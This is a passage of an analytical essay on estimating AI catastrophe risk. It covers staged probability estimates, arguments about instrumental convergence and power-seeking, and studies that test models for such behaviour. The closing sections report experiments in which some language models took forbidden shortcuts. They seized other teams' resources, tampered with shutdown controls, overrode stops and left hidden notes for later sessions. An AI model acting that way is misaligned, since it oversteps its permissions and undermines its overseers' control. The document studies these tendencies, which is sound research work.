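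### Can a forecaster show that they have updated enough?

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each. Yudkowsky called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied within days, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that he had conditioned every estimate on the earlier failures not happening, and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first.

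He also denied looking for a low answer. He had wanted cryonics to work, had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and would have signed up if his total had reached it.

But Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen A, B and C happen and having fully absorbed them, and he counted this as a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He had tried to allow for it. For example, he gave a low probability to one possible failure, that simulating the frozen person's mind would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

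A commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought that Kaufman had probably still missed some updates. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, one possible explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, so nearly all the later risks would shrink. The commenter concluded that adjusting about 30 estimates for every such possibility is a daunting task, not that Kaufman was badly wrong.

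The chain rule guarantees that a product of correct conditional probabilities is correct, whether it has two factors or thirty. Any mistake is in the probabilities someone chose or in treating a step as necessary when it isn't. Several commenters disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate by pointing to its list of stages, without identifying an error.

The same dispute arose more recently over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog split the route to catastrophe into five stages. He gave a 90% chance that people will build artificial superintelligence, a 30% chance that it will be misaligned by default, a 30% chance that better alignment methods will also fail, a 40% chance that no near-disaster will prompt a shutdown, and an 80% chance that the AI will then be able to overpower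 humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the earlier ones.

Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't remove the danger. He objected especially to the reviewer's appeal to an "outside view" at each step, meaning a judgement based on general considerations instead of the details of the case. By the fourth or fifth step, the forecaster is supposed to be picturing a specific and rather strange world. Harms imagined somebody estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence one year at a time, and giving each year 99% because that feels like a sensible default. Over a hundred years this produces a 63% chance of extinction, even though the forecaster hasn't thought about any particular year.

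The reviewer's two 30% figures show why the disagreement is hard to settle. If alignment fails by default, that is some evidence that alignment is difficult, so the chance that better methods will also fail should be higher than it looked at the start. The reviewer's second 30% may already include this increase, perhaps from 15%, or it may just repeat his general optimism. To find out, you would have to ask him what he believed before he imagined the first failure. If the second figure should have been 50%, his total would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%.

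### How strong is the evidence of a bias?

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay by the LessWrong user AronT, tries to justify the claim more rigorously. AronT is about 75% confident that the method systematically gives answers that are too low, and thinks other writers emphasize omitted routes too much and insufficient updating too little.

AronT's data come from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, most of whom gave a credence for each of its six premises. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, he calculated whether reviewers who gave a higher credence to one also tended to give a higher credence to the other. He used log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. The correlation was positive for 13 pairs. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 13 or more positive correlations would occur about 0.4% of the time.

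AronT then says readers should put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent because they all come from the same few people, so one reviewer who is pessimistic about everything can raise many of them together. He left out one of the anonymous reviewers. Soares had given combined figures for groups of premises, and AronT divided these evenly within each group, which makes some of Soares's entries agree by construction. AronT also points out that data being unlikely under chance does not mean chance is unlikely given the data, and he wonders whether he would have included the result if it had gone against him.

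The correlations show that some reviewers are more pessimistic than others across the premises, but they don't prove that any one reviewer updated too little. These differences in pessimism still matter if you are unsure whose outlook to trust. Suppose one adviser gives 0.9 to each of six premises, another gives 0.3 to each, and you think they are equally likely to be right. The first adviser's product is 53% and the second's is below 0.1%, so your estimate should be about 27%. If you instead average their numbers for each premise, you get 0.6 each time and a product of 4.7%. As in the campaigner example, a hidden factor affects every premise, and here it is whether the pessimist is right.

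AronT thinks this is the usual situation, because people seldom estimate the probability of catastrophe unless someone else is worried about it. Each step that comes true should then increase your trust in the worried person, even if you can't follow their reasoning. He compares this to a trader who has bet against the market on a different company each day and lost every time. The trader should hesitate before the next bet, even without new information about that company.

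He supports the idea with a theorem about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner, defined mathematically, which assigns probabilities to statements it can't yet prove or refute and improves them as it goes on calculating. Take a simple procedure that produces an endless series of statements, ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, all consistent with the reasoner's axioms. AronT's result is that

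Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as *n* → ∞.

Here Pₙ is the reasoner's probability at stage *n*. If the reasoner assumes that the first *n* statements are true, the probability it gives the next one approaches 1 as *n* grows. This holds even if no statement logically follows from the others. The reasoner in effect learns to trust whatever procedure is producing the statements.

The theorem makes Soares's advice about extreme later probabilities seem less like special pleading. But it describes only the limit, not how fast the probabilities rise, so six steps may be far too few for the effect to matter. The theorem's statements also come from a simple procedure that the reasoner can learn to recognise, whereas Carlsmith chose his premises because he thought his conclusion needed them, and he doubted several of them himself. Agreement with the first three premises would be evidence for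 some people's general outlook, though how much is not obvious.

AronT says he has several times seen people assert that staged estimates turn out too low, but he has not found good evidence that they do. He notes that very good forecasters use the method by default. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, remembered its top forecasters using the method all the time and didn't recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. A commenter under a repost of Yudkowsky's piece saw no particular evidence that the error was common and worried much more about people trusting flimsy, oversimplified models. These are recollections and impressions, but Yudkowsky's case rests on two examples, and nobody knows yet how cryonics will turn out.

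Kaufman asked for more cases and offered one in which the method works. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the proportions who get through each step, and he says this does much better than guessing the overall rate. A business can count how many of the thousands of visitors who reach the payment page go on to pay, and that proportion is already conditional on every earlier step. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable data on worlds in which misaligned systems sought power, so they have to imagine such a world to estimate the probability that disempowerment would follow.

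## Routes left out, and which outcome gets the long list

A forecaster could get every conditional probability right and still underestimate the risk, because catastrophe may also happen in futures where one of the listed steps is false. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps therefore gives only a lower bound, which equals the full probability of catastrophe only if every step is necessary.

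Carlsmith calls his own 5% a lower bound even for the narrow event he is estimating, an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, and he gives examples of what it misses. Someone might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy. Researchers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. A system that lacks one of the properties he specifies, such as an accurate picture of what power would bring it, might seek power anyway. For all such cases together he would add "a percentage point or two".

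On his figures, there is a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, so adding one or two percentage points for those futures amounts to giving them a 1 or 2% chance of this kind of catastrophe. He says he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that a premise was false.

Soares puts more weight on the omitted routes, though he doesn't say how much. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he mentions accidental deployment and, more generally, strange, surprising ways in which events might violate some clause of the argument. Carlsmith replied that most of his premises leave little room for this, because nearly any story in which AI systems take over includes enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. A catastrophe could bypass the premises about incentives and the difficulty of alignment (for instance,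 alignment might be easy and people might bungle it anyway), but he doubted that such cases made up close to half of the risk.

Carlsmith's reply seems right, because the estimate misses routes to catastrophe only if catastrophe can happen without one of the steps. It answers Soares's second category less well, since nobody can list surprises in advance. But omitted routes can't explain most of the disagreement, which is mainly about the steps themselves. Soares's own credences for a three-step version of the argument multiply to 77%, which leaves at most 23 percentage points for everything outside it.

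Routes that involve no power-seeking by AI may matter more. Carlsmith deliberately sets aside futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people or misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a partly disjunctive model and finds that existential catastrophes without loss of control over AI are comparable in probability to those with it. If so, an argument that covers only loss of control could miss a large share of the total risk. Bentham's Bulldog multiplies five stages to reach an estimate of 2.6%. Harms points out that this estimate excludes deliberate misuse, to which Bentham's Bulldog gives 8%, about three times as much. Merging the drives into one power-seeking premise still leaves misuse out, because a system that obeys a malicious owner need not seek power itself.

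### Splitting survival

Multiplying a long list of middling estimates gives a low probability to whichever outcome requires every item on the list. In Carlsmith's list, that outcome is catastrophe. Soares makes it survival, with an argument that humanity will live to see 2070 only if three conditions hold: people have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and leave a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares says these are not his own numbers.

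An appendix to Carlsmith's report had already restated his premises as reasons why things will be fine, and he again arrived at about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares is not reassured, because the restated argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of the reasons is enough for survival. Middling estimates therefore push the chance of survival towards (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, which is 7/8 for three reasons and 63/64 for six. This is equivalent to the earlier pull of the risk of catastrophe towards 1 in 2ⁿ. Carlsmith answered that he had meant the restatement mainly to counter a framing effect, in which people think it more virtuous to be sceptical and so give low probabilities to whatever they are asked about. Soares would prefer to compare a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival and work out why they disagree.

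The weak point in the three-condition argument is its assumption that humanity survives only if all three conditions hold. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if advanced AI arrives within 20 years, and that a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when any of them fails, its total probability is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, roughly twice the 22.5% from multiplying the three conditions. An argument that multiplies conditions for survival can therefore leave out routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's argument leaves out routes to catastrophe.

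Harms's forecaster splits survival much more finely, giving humanity a 99% chance of getting through each of 100 years and arriving at a 63% chance of doom. This leaves out no route, since surviving a century requires surviving every year of it, but the years are related. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people find a lasting solution before the first year begins, which reduces the danger to zero, and that otherwise the risk is 2% a year. The first year's risk is 1%, as the forecaster thought, but the risk over the century is 43%. Each safe year makes it more likely that the solution exists, and a forecaster who repeats 99% ignores this.

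Some arguments that alignment will fail resemble Harms's example. In these arguments, perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct their AI systems and the time when the systems are too strong to correct. The conclusion is that developers will fail, because they must handle every change correctly at the first attempt and nobody manages that in real life. But suppose success actually deserves a probability of 0.9. Someone who divides it into 24 steps and gives each a seemingly generous 0.95 gets 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. To get 0.9, they would have to give each step about 0.996, and few people would assign such a high probability 24 times.

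The list of 24 doesn't show that failure is likely unless there is a separate reason to think that success at the early items is little evidence of success at the later ones. A program that makes pictures people enjoy also has a long list of requirements. It has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together, and a failure at any of these would spoil the result. Such programs exist because learning to do one of these things well is closely related to learning the others. Whether alignment is similar is an open question. If developers repeatedly discover problems only after they occur, that is evidence that they will miss the next one too, and it would be a mistake to assign a high probability to success at each item given success at the earlier ones. A team that had anticipated every problem while the stakes were low would deserve more trust.

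### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, made the most systematic attempt to estimate risk from the survival side. They sort the ways humanity might survive into four:

- Technical plateau. Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau. Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment. Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
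- Oversight. People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If that chance is 10%, the risk is 0.01%, and if it is 90%, the risk is about 66%.

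Despite the paper's title, catastrophe is the outcome with the long list of conditions. Humanity can survive by any of four routes, so catastrophe requires all four to fail, and middling estimates for each failure lower the risk just as they do for Carlsmith's six premises. The paper nonetheless uses the method to challenge optimists. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still put the chance of survival through alignment or oversight, if neither plateau happens, at 75% or more to keep the risk to 5%. The authors conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. This is close to the 6.25% that results from giving each of the four failures a 50% chance, so Soares's worry about the format applies here too.

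Each probability in the calculation is conditional on the failure of the earlier layers, so the calculation doesn't assume that the layers are independent. But a reader who thinks about each layer separately will probably supply unconditional numbers, and Cappelen and colleagues encourage this by calling the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent". They later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible humans and fallible tools are a problem for both, and an AI system in strategic conflict with humanity would be both misaligned and harder to control.

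The size of the resulting error depends on how much the layers have in common. In the table, every layer has an overall 50% chance of failing. Where layers share a cause, the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each of those layers fails with probability 0.8 if the problem is hard and 0.2 if it is easy.

| Relation between the layers | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| All independent | 6.25% |
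| Alignment and oversight share a cause | 8.5% |
| All four share a cause | 20.6% |
| All four always fail together | 50% |

The second row seems closest to what the paper describes, since a scientific barrier to powerful AI probably has little to do with the reliability of shutdown switches. If so, the correction is modest.

Some of the dependence between layers may also make them less likely to fail together than independent layers would be. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, a ban might have followed. In this story, an early success of one layer, oversight, weakens another, the cultural plateau.

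The oversight layer contains another long list, this one of conditions for survival. The authors argue that oversight has to work for many systems in many places over thousands of years, and that small risks will build up across these "somewhat independent events". At a 0.1% risk each year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years is only 5%. This is Harms's example over a longer period, and the result depends just as much on whether someone finds a lasting solution. The paper gives a reason to doubt that any solution would last: new capabilities will keep appearing before safety methods catch up, and developers will be tempted to give up some control for more power. That makes its long list more defensible than an unexplained 99% for every year, though it is hard to say how far it justifies treating distant centuries as separate risks.

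The four stories may also leave out a way for humanity to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. Humanity survives even though no plateau has occurred, the systems aren't aligned, and people aren't overseeing them. Omitting a survival story makes the estimated risk too high, while omitting a route to destruction makes it too low. Dung therefore treats the survival method as an upper bound and arguments like Carlsmith's as a lower bound, and recommends using both. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

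Adding a fifth category for "everything else" would make the list logically complete, but Dung doesn't think it would help, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound and are happy to add a fifth story about many competing systems. They doubt that the overestimate is large, because someone who lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party (illness, a better party, a babysitter who cancels) will usually have covered the actual reason. The comparison favours them a little too much, since people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of living alongside extremely powerful AI.

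A fifth survival story given the customary 50% would halve the estimated risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, while one given 10% would lower it only to 5.6%. The bounds are only as reliable as the credences behind them, and they must concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% covers power-seeking AI up to 2070, whereas the 6.25% in *AI Survival Stories* covers thousands of years and includes misuse by terrorists, so the two figures don't bound the same quantity.

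### A longer list of drives

If any one drive is enough to cause catastrophe, the drives are alternative routes, and adding more to the list should raise the estimated risk or leave it unchanged. Someone who lists five such drives, gives each a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, and multiplies the five chances together gets 0.03%, which must be wrong because it is lower than the 20% risk from any one drive.

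Other lists in the AI risk literature have this structure. Sotala surveys several ways an AI system might become dangerously capable, gain autonomy or turn against humanity, and stresses that there are many routes to disaster. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists advantages that AI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and says that many of them would each be enough for AI to outperform humans quickly. Adding an item to either list gives a critic more to refute.

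But a list of sufficient drives also makes survival conjunctive, since humanity is safe only if every drive on it turns out to be harmless. Soares, writing as So8res (2022), accepts this picture of the problem as a whole in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He says that most possible outcomes are ruinous, that avoiding ruin means following a narrow course, and that the probability of ruin is above 90%. The picture may be accurate, but it invites the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Slightly generous estimates for enough separate dangers will make catastrophe look nearly certain, and simply calling the case "disjunctive" can leave that impression without giving estimates a reader could check.

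How much risk a new drive adds depends on how likely it is to lead to catastrophe when all the earlier drives prove harmless. If five independent drives each have a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the first has a 20% chance but each later one has only a 5% chance given that the earlier ones prove harmless, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 35%. The later chances could be this low if the drives have a common source, so that a world in which self-protection is harmless is probably one in which AI systems don't pursue goals dangerously at all.

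Some additions to the list should add no new route to catastrophe. Omohundro's 2013 grouping puts goal preservation and self-copying under self-protection, so listing all three separately only makes the list longer. Resource acquisition is a better candidate for a separate route, because even a system with no need to protect itself might take the energy and land that people live on.

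## What a single power premise can hide

Carlsmith warns that a very short argument can hide how much has to be true. This warning applies to his own power premise, to which he gives a single credence even though several separate claims may have to hold for it to be true.

Suppose the premise contains three claims. You assign a probability of 0.95 to the first, 0.6 to the second if the first is true, and 0.3 to the third if the first two are true. The probability of the whole premise is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.17. Someone who thinks mainly about the first claim, with a small discount for doubt, might give the whole premise 0.8. If that person would accept your three figures when considering the claims one at a time, their 0.8 is nearly five times as high as it should be.

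### Three claims about power

Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims that other writers tend to run together. Applied to power, they are:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

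The first claim is about goals and the second is about agents, which usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. To get from the first claim to the second, you have to show that nothing else an AI system cares about will outweigh the usefulness of power.

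The third claim specifies how much power an agent seeks. Most people pursue money by working for a salary, few rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find ruling the world unappealing. So an agent could pursue power all its life, as most people do, and the third claim could still be false of it.

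An argument for the first claim is easily mistaken for an argument for the third, because both can be shortened to "AI systems will seek power". Carlsmith's remark that power is useful almost by definition makes the first claim close to certain, but it is little evidence of how far any system will go. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found limited empirical evidence of power-seeking but thought that conceptual arguments and formal proofs justified a stronger expectation that it would arise in some AI systems. The main proofs concern what would be best for an agent with a given goal, so using them to predict power-seeking already moves from the first claim towards the second. Hadshar calls the overall evidence inconclusive and keeps disempowerment as a separate step, which a reader given only one premise cannot judge separately.

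Misalignment comes in degrees, so restricting Carlsmith's premise to misaligned systems does not by itself close the gap. A misaligned system may lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks, but it may also be harmless, like his example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of its goals, a system would have to care far too little about that harm, or care so much about something else that the harm hardly counted. The failures that researchers have observed in training are much milder, such as that of a system that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head.

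Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about behaviour, because Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, found a stark gap between models' stated knowledge of safety policies and their behaviour when a task put them under pressure.

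In one respect, Thorstad asks for more than Carlsmith needs. The second and third claims concern a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's premise requires only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. Suppose there are 1,000 such systems and each has a 0.2% chance of seeking power on a dangerous scale. If their motives are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. If all are copies of one model and share its motives, the chance is 0.2%. The premise could therefore be very likely or very unlikely depending on how many separately motivated systems there are, which it doesn't specify.

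The premise also falls between Thorstad's second and third claims, because it requires enormous damage but not full disempowerment. If someone reads the third claim into the power premise and then multiplies by a separate probability that the problem will grow into disempowerment, they may count some of the same doubt twice. The single premise would then make the estimate too low.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

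The proofs that Hadshar had in mind include a theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends on which state it is in. A reward function says how much each state is worth to the agent, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much as possible. The power of a state *s* is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

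Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the total reward from following the best policy from *s* onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

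According to the theorem, one state has at least as much power as another for most reward functions if the futures open to an agent in the first include a copy of those open to it in the second, possibly with the states relabelled. By a companion result, moving to the state with more options also tends to be optimal under some further conditions. "Most" here means that if the rewards of any reward function are swapped among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the state with more options as favour the other.

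For example, suppose an agent will end up in one of three states and stay there, and cares only about which one. It can let someone switch it off, or go through a door and choose between states A and B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of these, so going through the door is best in the other four. With 99 states behind the door, going through it would be best in 99% of the arrangements. Few reward functions favour being switched off because it rules out every other future.

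This is a precise version of Thorstad's first claim. It extends to the second claim only for agents that act optimally and whose rewards are as likely to favor one outcome as another. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to move from optimal policies to those that real systems learn, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

Training doesn't assign rewards at random, and Thorstad argues that this matters a great deal. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could in principle have had those two values swapped, but that doesn't mean this person came close to being a robber. There are many crimes one could commit against her, so most rearrangements of the person's values would favour some crime. But the number of possible crimes doesn't make the person much more likely to commit one.

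Counting states can also favour a harmless outcome. Thorstad imagines adding a large network of states, called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave and where it only counts sheep. If 97 of these states are added to the example behind a second door, alongside A, B and being switched off, the best state is one of the 97 in 97% of arrangements. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers can protect humanity by giving AI systems access to Dreamland. But a sensible agent would more likely value the sheep-counting states alike because they are much the same. The number of states behind a door is then a poor guide to what the agent will do, including when the door leads away from being switched off.

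The theorem doesn't establish the third claim. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future and follow optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that they give little argument for this step, and that power in the theorem's sense means only being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent whose goal is to benefit humanity also has reason to seek that kind of power.

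### What kind of power, and over whom?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker conclusion with fewer assumptions about what an agent wants. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events, maximises expected utility, and has goals drawn at random without favouring any outcome. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one option would leave the agent able to do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

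These results may look trivial because, as Gallow points out in a passage Tarsney quotes, power is worth having by definition if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost. Tarsney answers that the results also imply something about costs, since an agent that gains options in every direction will accept at least a small risk to get them. But Tarsney concedes that real choices almost always close off some options while opening others. Gallow's doubts about disempowerment depend on this tradeoff. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might remove options because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

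When two positions each open some options and close others, there may be no sense in which one gives more power that would help predict which an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the chance of a satisfactory outcome for two kinds of agent.

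| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and the one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. The premise that an AI will seek power can therefore cover quite different behaviour. One system might guard against a single bad outcome and otherwise leave people alone, while another might push as hard as it can for the one outcome it wants.

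The ambiguity matters much less if an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a chance would tempt almost any agent that maximises expected utility, unless the agent expects to do very well without that power or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest has no real chance of anything like absolute power, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

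A single credence in the power premise averages over worlds where some AI system is within reach of near-absolute power and worlds where none is. Suppose you think the first kind of world has a 20% chance, and you give the premise 0.9 there and 0.3 otherwise. Your overall credence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. Less than half of that comes from the first kind of world, where disempowerment seems most likely to follow. Someone who gives the premise 0.42 in both kinds of world has the same overall credence, but only a fifth of it comes from the first kind. The two of you should therefore disagree about the bridge from the premise to disempowerment, even though you give the premise the same credence.

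The words "over humans" add one more condition, which is conflict between the AI and people. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them proposed. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, yet none has disempowered the others. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. A misaligned system and the people trying to correct it seem likely to be in that position, but the usefulness of power doesn't establish that they will be.

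### The case for merging the drives

None of this shows that merging the drives into one premise was a mistake. The best argument for merging them is that you can be confident an AI system will seek power without knowing which drive will cause it. Similarly, a homeowner who leaves the house open for a month can expect a burglary without knowing whether the burglar will use the door or the window.

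Tarsney's reason for treating the drives as one is that survival, resources, information and better reasoning all add to an agent's power to pursue its goals. Several writers leave open which drive will operate. Carlsmith's hypothesis is that strategic agents will have incentives to gain and maintain "various types of power". Dung and Bales and colleagues also use definitions of instrumental convergence that don't specify a drive.

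The drives may also share a cause, such as a system's planning towards some objective. For someone who believes they do, assigning one credence to that cause is more accurate than assigning a separate credence to each of the five drives.

But a common cause justifies merging the drives only with one another. It explains why a system that protects itself would also gather resources, but not how far it would go in doing either. Someone could be sure that a system with one of the five drives would have them all and still give low credence to Thorstad's third claim. The power premise also merges different degrees of power-seeking, and the good argument for merging the drives doesn't support that.

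### Do the drives occur together in tests?

If a common cause produces the drives, AI models that show one of them should tend to show the others. Researchers can check this only by measuring the drives separately, and they often don't. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that experimenters use a model's refusal to shut down as a proxy for power-seeking. They then count a result about self-protection as a result about power, which assumes the connection they could have tested.

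In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models the same seven tasks in a simulated computer workplace. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut. In two tasks, the shortcut was to take resources, either cloud credits that belonged to another team or computing time under an account the model had not been assigned. In two others, it was to tamper with the controls that would shut down a machine or end a training run. In the other three, it was to override a maintenance stop, draw on a restricted reserve to pass an audit, or leave hidden notes for future sessions. They ran every task under eight conditions, three times per model, making 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), according to automatic checks with two corrections by hand.

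The conditions varied one thing at a time, with 210 runs in each.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
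| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut are the most informative about a common cause. The only intended difference between them was whether the shortcut helped, and the count fell from 17 to 1 when it didn't. Models seem to take such steps partly because the steps are useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But the steps were useful for one assigned task, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish convergence across different final goals. They also found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Moving credits between departments falls far short of what Thorstad's third claim describes.

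The evidence on whether the behaviours occur together is mixed. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, while the other eight models did so in 2.2%. The Google pair had the higher rate in all seven tasks, which suggests that a model prone to one kind of shortcut is prone to others. But the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few models and tasks. The experimenters' 95% interval for the gap, which allows for this, ran from about 3 to 28 percentage points.

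The tasks differed just as sharply. Three of them (the other team's credits, the maintenance stop and the machine awaiting shutdown) produced 73 of the 86 cases. The rate was about 10% in those three tasks and 1.4% in the other four combined. Each group contains one task about taking resources and one about shutdown controls, so the split doesn't match the names of the drives. The comparison is rough, partly because the count for the machine task also includes forged submissions. Still, even "resource acquisition" may be too broad a category for predicting what a model will do, so returning to the old list of drives wouldn't by itself reveal all the variation.

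Hardly any of these models took the shortcut at a rate close to the 5.1% average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, while the two Google models did in about one run in six. Because Carlsmith's premise requires only that some systems seek power, the highest rates are more relevant to it than the average.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested more models on a wider range of behaviour and scored power-seeking separately from self-preservation. They put 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, and an AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better conduct. A single common factor accounted for 60.2% of the differences between models, so a model that behaved well in one respect usually behaved well in others.

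Power-seeking scores had a correlation of 0.74 with this factor, compared with −0.11 for self-preservation scores. The factor therefore accounts for about 54% of the variation in power-seeking and 1% of the variation in self-preservation (the squares of the correlations). Knowing how well a model behaves in general helps a fair amount in predicting whether it seeks power, but almost not at all in predicting how it responds to the prospect of shutdown. If this result holds up, a premise that treats self-preservation as part of power-seeking combines two tendencies that vary separately.

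The pattern is tentative, partly because the study had fewer models than behaviours and a larger sample could change it. Self-preservation also belongs to the category on which the models scored best and differed least, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly all the scores are similar. One scenario consists of asking the model whether it would like its developers to remove its kill switch, which tests what it says more than what it does. A separate measure, of bias towards the model's own continuation, sounds much like self-preservation but had a correlation of 0.50 with the general factor.

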